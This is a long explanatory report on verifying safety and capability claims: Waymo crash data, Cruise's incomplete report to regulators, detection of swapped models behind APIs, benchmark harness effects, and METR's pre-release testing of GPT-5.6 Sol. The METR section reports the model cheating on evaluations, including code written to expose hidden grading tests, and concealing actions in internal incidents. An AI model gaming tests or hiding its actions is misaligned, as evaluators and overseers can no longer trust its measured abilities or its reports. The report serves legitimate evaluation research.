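| Injury crashes, 271 million miles | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious-injury or fatal crashes, 271 million miles | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Property-damage claims, 25.3 million miles | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Injury claims, 25.3 million miles | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72–99% |

The ranges account only for chance in Waymo's own count. They leave out the uncertainty in the human figure, which arises partly because many people never report minor crashes to the police, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This matters less for crashes that cause serious injuries, which are more likely to be reported.

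Claims are useful evidence because people who want money from Waymo have every reason to come forward. But claims can arrive long after a crash, and both injury claims were still open when the study came out. Outsiders also can't look up individual claims the way they can look up the federal reports.

### How much depends on Waymo's word

Waymo supplies its cars' mileage and reports where they drove, which determines the human crash rate to compare them with. It also writes its own crash reports, although other drivers, passengers and police officers can contradict them. The human crash records and Swiss Re's baseline come from other sources.

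Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about 5.5 times for its cars to be only as safe as human drivers. It reported 271 million miles, and human drivers would have about the same number of injury crashes, 185, in 49 million miles.

The size of the fleet offers a rough check on Waymo's mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the cars drove roughly 100 million in the next six months. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*) and 4,488 in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Those counts imply between 120 and 180 miles per car per day, which is plausible for a taxi. If Waymo had inflated its mileage more than fivefold,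 each car would be driving only 20 to 35 miles a day, and city residents would probably notice thousands of idle robotaxis.

Researchers can also check some claims without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix among human drivers. If injury crashes fall by 80% overall and by 96% at intersections, intersections' share of the remaining injury crashes should be a fifth of what it is for humans. The paper found that the mix of crashes had shifted in the direction that Waymo's results predict. This supports Waymo's claims about which crashes it avoids best, but it can't show that the overall crash rate is low.

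A cumulative rate also covers many versions of the software. If an update last month made the cars somewhat worse, a rate that goes back years would barely change.

### Why deaths take longer to measure

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If the true figure is 1.25, the rule of three gives the distance that a fleet must drive without a death to show that its rate is no higher:

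3 ÷ (1.25 ÷ 100,000,000) = 240 million miles

A fleet with one death needs about 380 million miles to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and a fleet with two needs about 500 million. Waymo's 271 million miles are barely enough even with no deaths. If the count ignores fault, it also includes deaths that somebody else caused, for example by speeding into a stationary robotaxi.

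Measuring the death rate takes much longer. The random error in a count is about the square root of the count, so an estimate that is accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 7.7 billion miles to reach that number.

Injury crashes are about 300 times as common as deaths. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's fleet now covers in a month, enough for a useful comparison. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it doesn't rule out a fault that very rarely causes harm but can be fatal when it does. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for city taxis, because it includes rural roads.

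### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car pulled over instead of staying where it was because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

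Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Those who briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) didn't mention it. They had decided to let a 45-second video "speak for itself". In the NHTSA meeting, the internet connection faltered, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it.

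NHTSA asked for the file, and Cruise sent the whole video at 1:40 that afternoon. At 2:37 Cruise filed its written report, which left out the dragging even though the form required "post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report said he didn't know about the dragging at the time. His supervisors reviewed the draft without discussing whether to add the dragging. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a federal crash report on 3 November, a month after the accident.

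DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees believed they had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel couldn't settle the question but thought Cruise had probably played the full video over a bad connection. Employees told the law firm that a colleague from the meeting had been relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

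Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to report its traffic violations, software updates and mileage by zip code every 90 days. The settlement thus gave NHTSA mileage data that its general order doesn't require from any company. A review of Cruise's earlier crash reports found four more that needed extra detail about what its cars had done.

Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 fine. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and accepted responsibility. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms. In January, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The firm had unlimited access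 to Cruise's documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview any of the officials Cruise had briefed.

Cruise reported that its car had hit a pedestrian but left out that the car then dragged her. The omission would not have distorted a count of injuries, but it hid a software problem. Without the dragging, the crash could have happened to any driver, because another driver's car had thrown the woman in front of a car that could not stop in time. Dragging her was a mistake no attentive human would make, and every Cruise car with that software might have repeated it. The evidence was on Cruise's servers, and NHTSA discovered the dragging only because it had asked for the video and watched it.

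### When the public can't read the narrative

A company can also legally withhold the narrative. Tesla did so in 2025 for crashes of its new robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, while Waymo left its narratives public. Outsiders can still count Tesla's crashes by severity, because the other fields show how badly anyone was hurt and what the car was doing before the crash. But they can't tell, for example, why a car reversed into a pole or whether it did so on its own.

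The second question matters because remote staff sometimes control robotaxis. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, including one that Tesla classified as a remote operator collision. Without that detail, a reader would probably blame the software for a human's mistake. If remote operators often prevent crashes, a low crash rate is also partly due to them, but crash reports don't record those interventions.

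### Faults that don't cause crashes

The federal order covers only crashes, so the data omit dangerous driving by a robotaxi that doesn't hit anything. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which were known only from social media.

Outsiders have since found several such faults in Waymo's cars. In June 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its robotaxis had driven past signs marking freeway ramps as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Recalls of this kind are usually software updates that don't require taking the cars to a garage. In July, the head of NHTSA complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving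 Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

The freeway problem came back in November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have appeared in the crash statistics.

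These incidents show that the cars don't reliably obey road closures, but they don't refute the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that a human would not have.

The best-documented fault concerns school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, but people in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo's cars driving past. Much of the Austin evidence came from cameras that the school district mounts on its buses. Waymo said that it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported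 incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the fix was in place.

The fix therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo's cars drove far more miles in the year after the update, so they must have met more school buses, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The bus cameras record violations without Waymo's help, but to calculate how often its cars fail to stop, NHTSA also needs to know how often they stop correctly. The most complete record of that is in Waymo's driving logs.

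## Released models that outsiders can only query

Anyone can send prompts to most released AI models, and a tester with a small budget can send thousands. But the tester receives only text from a computer the provider controls. The provider decides which model and settings to use, and it can change either between requests.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama 4*, by the programmer Willison, reproduces the announcement, which attributed that rating to an "experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this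 version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Maverick that people could download was not the version on the leaderboard, and users soon noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the ranked version had given longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also ranked the released version, which came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

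The votes were real, and Meta had used the word "experimental", but most readers wrongly inferred that the second-placed model was the one Meta was releasing. The mistake was discovered within days because anyone could use the released version, and the two models wrote very differently.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score listed at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test it again. Arena treats scores from before the release as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

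Developers may still test several anonymous variants and choose which to release. If chance typically moves each rating by ten points, the luckiest of ten equally good variants will score about 15 points above its true level. The new votes correct for that luck, but not for a developer choosing the variant voters like best over a more accurate one.

### Comparing an interface with a reference copy

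Most substitutions would be harder to spot than Maverick's emojis. A company that sells access to somebody else's model can save money by quietly running a smaller model, or a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A tester can learn little from a single answer, because language models choose their words partly at random and their answers to the same prompt can vary. The tester therefore needs to compare many answers from the interface with many from a reference copy that the tester runs.

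Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a cheap way to compare the two sets. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character or token. They do this for pairs within each set and for pairs with one answer from each, and calculate

D = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the interface's set) − 2 × (average match across the sets)

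If the same model with the same settings wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 10, then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether 6 is larger than chance would produce, the tester can split all the answers randomly into two new sets, recalculate D, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

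Gao and colleagues simulated this with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against versions that were quantized or had a hidden watermark. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but detected a close relative from Meta's Llama family only about three times in four.

"Model Equality Testing" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one provider. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, who worked on the study, had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is public, so anyone can run the same test on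 current endpoints.

A provider can fail a test even when it runs the right model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its version of the smallest Llama 3 model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference answers, which a different randomness setting could explain.

### Substitutions that the tests miss

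A provider that expects audits can make substitution harder to detect by using another model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantized model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name is even less useful, because a hidden instruction can make it give another company's name, and models can seldom report their own size or precision correctly.

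Tests must also avoid flagging honest providers, which choose the temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), penalties for repetition and a default system prompt, usually without telling anyone. Allowing for these differences makes a test less sensitive. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two earlier tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test detected a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time.

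Their own method works on one answer at a time. It runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising each token is, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for the whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) ÷ √(variance of the total)

Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the scores average near zero. A substitute's answers tend to remain individually unusual after this adjustment, and the method counts those with z above 3. If z followed a bell curve, about one answer in 740 would exceed 3, or 0.27 in a batch of 200. Honest settings produce more than that, and in one of the four test conditions Mei and colleagues had to set the alarm to trigger at more than seven such answers.

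They tried the method on 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the method detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model produced a quarter of the answers. A provider partway through an upgrade might serve such a mixture. The method also falsely flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% to 99% of audits.

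*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to distinguish a swapped model from changed settings. The test flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time and a different model 78% of the time. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had only switched between minimal and high reasoning effort, so a flag is weak evidence of fraud. Secure hardware that certifies which model ran would be much more reliable, but the provider has to install it.

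### Closed models have no reference copy

Mei and colleagues could calculate how improbable each token was under the claimed model because they had its weights. Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so the best reference they can get is the developer's own interface. That is enough to test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen prompts with the known response patterns of many models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution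 that fingerprints are probabilistic, so a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. *KBF* (2026) used a different fingerprint, based on questions about obscure facts that the genuine model can only just answer correctly, and found 7 of 28 resold endpoints inconsistent with their references. Most of the seven were supposed to be premium Claude models.

Comparing a reseller's model with the developer's own interface cannot test the developer. If OpenAI's interface served a weaker model than the one described in its safety report, an honest reseller would pass along the same weaker model and match the interface perfectly. Outsiders can only compare the developer's interface with its own past. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded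 the probabilities of the next token. In laboratory trials on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. However, it requires endpoints to return token probabilities, a form of grey-box access, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. They look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, because even a tiny change to the model will shift those odds. They found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tried.

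Both methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt, different hardware or a fault that the developer hasn't noticed. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so outside monitoring could help developers too. If the interface never served the model that the developer evaluated, both methods would miss the mismatch because there would be no change to detect.

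### Two settings that tripled a score

Even when outsiders have the right model, they can badly underestimate it. ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

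OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% score comes from a separate, semi-private set of games, so it isn't the baseline for "tripled".

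François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He thought companies could use different settings if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. An earlier trial, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gave ARC Prize reason to be wary of custom harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

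ARC Prize now publishes results for both set-ups. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The gap was far larger at low reasoning effort, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher score is the relevant one for finding out what a model can do. An evaluator of dangerous abilities who had only the 17.5% score would have been seriously misled. The higher score requires more trust, because OpenAI keeps the retained reasoning and ARC Prize can't read it.

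Both settings were open to any paying customer, so ARC Prize already had the access it needed to get the higher score. It hadn't settled how best to use that access, although Chollet said it had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length. OpenAI looked into the low score partly because ARC Prize had published an analysis of 160 attempts by earlier models. A developer has an obvious reason to investigate a score that makes its model look unintelligent, but much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

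### FrontierMath and access to the questions

The developer may also know more about the test than it should. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved at most 2%.

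Epoch then acknowledged in a revision of its paper that OpenAI had funded the work. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. He also said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

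There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check a promise about its training data. A developer could also benefit from the questions without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model, much as developers can choose between variants on Arena.

Epoch published the terms of the arrangement and began to hold back the solutions to 50 problems. For Tier 4, a harder set from 2025, it withheld 20 of the 48 problems from OpenAI. This makes cheating easier to check for, because a model that had learned the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI had. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the other 28. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't cheat, but it doesn't show whether o3 did.

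The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This was lower than the earlier score, but Epoch had used a newer set of problems and probably less computing power. The model had also changed. ARC Prize had tested o3 before its release for *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different version. Because of these differences, the two FrontierMath scores can't show whether access to the problems helped.

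Withholding test problems in advance doesn't keep them secret permanently, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain its semi-private tasks, gives its sponsors no access to them, and replaces its benchmarks roughly every year, but it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak. Arena, by contrast, shares users' conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. An evaluator who has the weights can run the test offline without showing anyone the questions.

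### What testers are allowed to do

Outsiders can run black-box tests without the provider's invitation, but they need an account, which the provider can close. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures or using a model's output to build competing models. Read literally, the first rule applies to researchers who test a model's safety training by trying to get past it. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films.

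In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts without an independent review. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. The promise about accounts matters at least as much as the one about lawsuits, because a ban stops the research immediately and costs the company almost nothing.

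American law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problems, such as account bans, came from the platforms' own rules, not copyright law. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

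Some companies voluntarily offer researchers protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise of protection for AI research that its clients can adopt. It covers only the systems of companies that adopt it.

Developers also restrict access by country. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic does not allow sales in unsupported regions and that OpenAI may suspend accounts used from them. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers that used shadow APIs worked in places such as China, where they could not buy access directly. On safety tests, the models resold through these APIs had harmfulness scores ranging from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. If researchers report a dangerous flaw in GPT-5 after testing it through a resold endpoint, neither they nor their readers can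 tell whether the flaw is in GPT-5 or in another model.

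## GPT-5.6 Sol: testing a model before its release

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking, but by then its users may already be able to do harm with it. Pre-deployment evaluation lets outsiders look for dangerous abilities earlier, but they need an invitation from the developer, because only the developer can run the model before its release. In 2026 OpenAI let METR test its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published a short report on 26 June, before the public could use the model.

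### What OpenAI supplied

METR tested the final checkpoint (saved version) of the model OpenAI planned to release. This supports the identity claim that the tested model is the released one. That claim is much weaker when evaluators get an early snapshot. Because METR reached the model through an interface, it had to trust OpenAI about which checkpoint it was testing. It could check this later by comparing its saved answers with the released model's, much as auditors check a reseller.

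OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual safeguards. This helps evaluators check claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the ordinary model doesn't complete a dangerous task, it may be unable to or it may be refusing. Testing a version that doesn't refuse largely rules out refusal as the explanation.

METR could read the model's raw chain of thought to see how it had reached an answer. This helps evaluators check existence claims, because a correct answer does not demonstrate a skill if the model copied it. The chain of thought also provides some evidence about hidden aims, although a model may not write down everything that influences it.

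A set-up guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helps evaluators draw out a model's full abilities, and so helps them check claims that the model lacks an ability. A model can look far weaker in someone else's harness than in its developer's, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

Lastly, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for a review of four AI companies. A questionnaire can cover the developer's conduct, which evaluators can't learn about by querying the model, but the answers are the developer's own claims.

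The access METR lists includes no weights, activations or records of everyday use, so METR could do little to verify claims about how often the model misbehaves in practice. OpenAI estimated this rate by replaying its employees' coding sessions with the new model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, about one task in 400 ended with the model doing something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Evaluators can't check this figure without access to those sessions.

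### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR collects human times for a set of software and research tasks (170 in the original paper), runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

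p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

If a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.6, then on a two-hour task, log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2, and the model succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. On a 32-hour task it succeeds about 23% of the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily reliable on every task a person can finish in a day. The eight hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model may need much less time.

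To estimate H, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than H, including long ones that the model often fails. METR was running out of such long tasks before GPT-5.6 Sol arrived. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set and altered or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved most of it. When a task set is nearly saturated, the estimates depend more on the statistical methods. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting one error in the statistical fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

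### Three estimates from the same runs

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures. Doing so here gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is almost six years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

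The results differ so much because the cheating affected several of the long tasks, which largely determine where the curve falls. For example, if a model solved nearly every task of up to four hours and cheated on most of the longer ones, counting the cheating as failure would make the curve drop soon after four hours. If the cheating counted as success, the curve would hardly drop within the range of the tasks, and the 50% point would be an extrapolation. Excluding those attempts would leave too little data to tell where the curve drops.

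Each way of handling the cheating also depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting it as failure gives 11.3 hours, which could be too low because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives 270 hours, which could be far too high because cheating doesn't demonstrate the skill being tested. Dropping the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, in which case the remaining tasks would overstate its ability.

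METR may also have missed some cheating and scored it as success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates it detects as lower bounds. How much a model cheats also depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, cites AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change the rate.

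METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. Evaluators might have got a better one by repairing the tasks and rerunning them with stricter instructions, but this takes time, and a model that has already solved most of the tasks also needs longer ones. The problem has continued with newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

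### What METR concluded without the measurement

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

These conclusions rested on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose claim METR was assessing. There is no sign that OpenAI misreported the scores, but readers can't check them from METR's report. The trend is independent of OpenAI and is reasonable evidence that a new model is probably not a huge leap. However, testing before release is partly meant to find out whether a new model has departed from the trend, which data on past models can't show.

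METR's conclusion was also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI classified the model as below "High" in self-improvement, while METR concluded only that it was below "Critical", a higher threshold. The claim that the model is below "High" therefore depends on OpenAI's tests.

METR focused on the model's abilities rather than its aims, because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It did see the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved or concealed its actions. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared the misbehaviour, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

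The argument is sound, but only for misbehaviour about as visible as the cheating was. METR itself warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-deployment testing can't settle whether they have, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That could be real progress, but a lower rate of detected cheating doesn't prove that the models cheat less.

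### Who could stop the report

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would review the report for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about safety. Because OpenAI still had the legal right to block some conclusions, METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

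OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from its contracts with evaluators. The clauses define an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using the model. Until the model is released, an evaluator who signs such terms needs written permission to publish even its own test scores. METR's contract may differ from the samples.

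Releasing the model removes only part of the restriction. METR said it could freely publish anything based only on information that had become public. Customers never received the railfree version or the raw chain of thought, so METR would presumably still need OpenAI's approval to publish evidence from either. Deeper access can therefore give an evaluator better evidence while giving the developer control over more of the report.

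METR has worked with Anthropic under two arrangements. For several 2026 models, METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study with much more internal information, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers of that study can't check this evidence, but they know it is missing, which they wouldn't necessarily learn from an edited summary.

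### Days allowed and depth of access

Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's summary of it gives the number of days METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers and evaluators have published this figure for some other models. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected many of these figures, with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so an individual figure could be wrong. METR itself reported the figures for two later models. It had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), and three weeks later it reported the same period for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

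| Model | Evaluator | Time allowed | What the evaluator received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | No figure published | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought, set-up guide, questionnaire answers |
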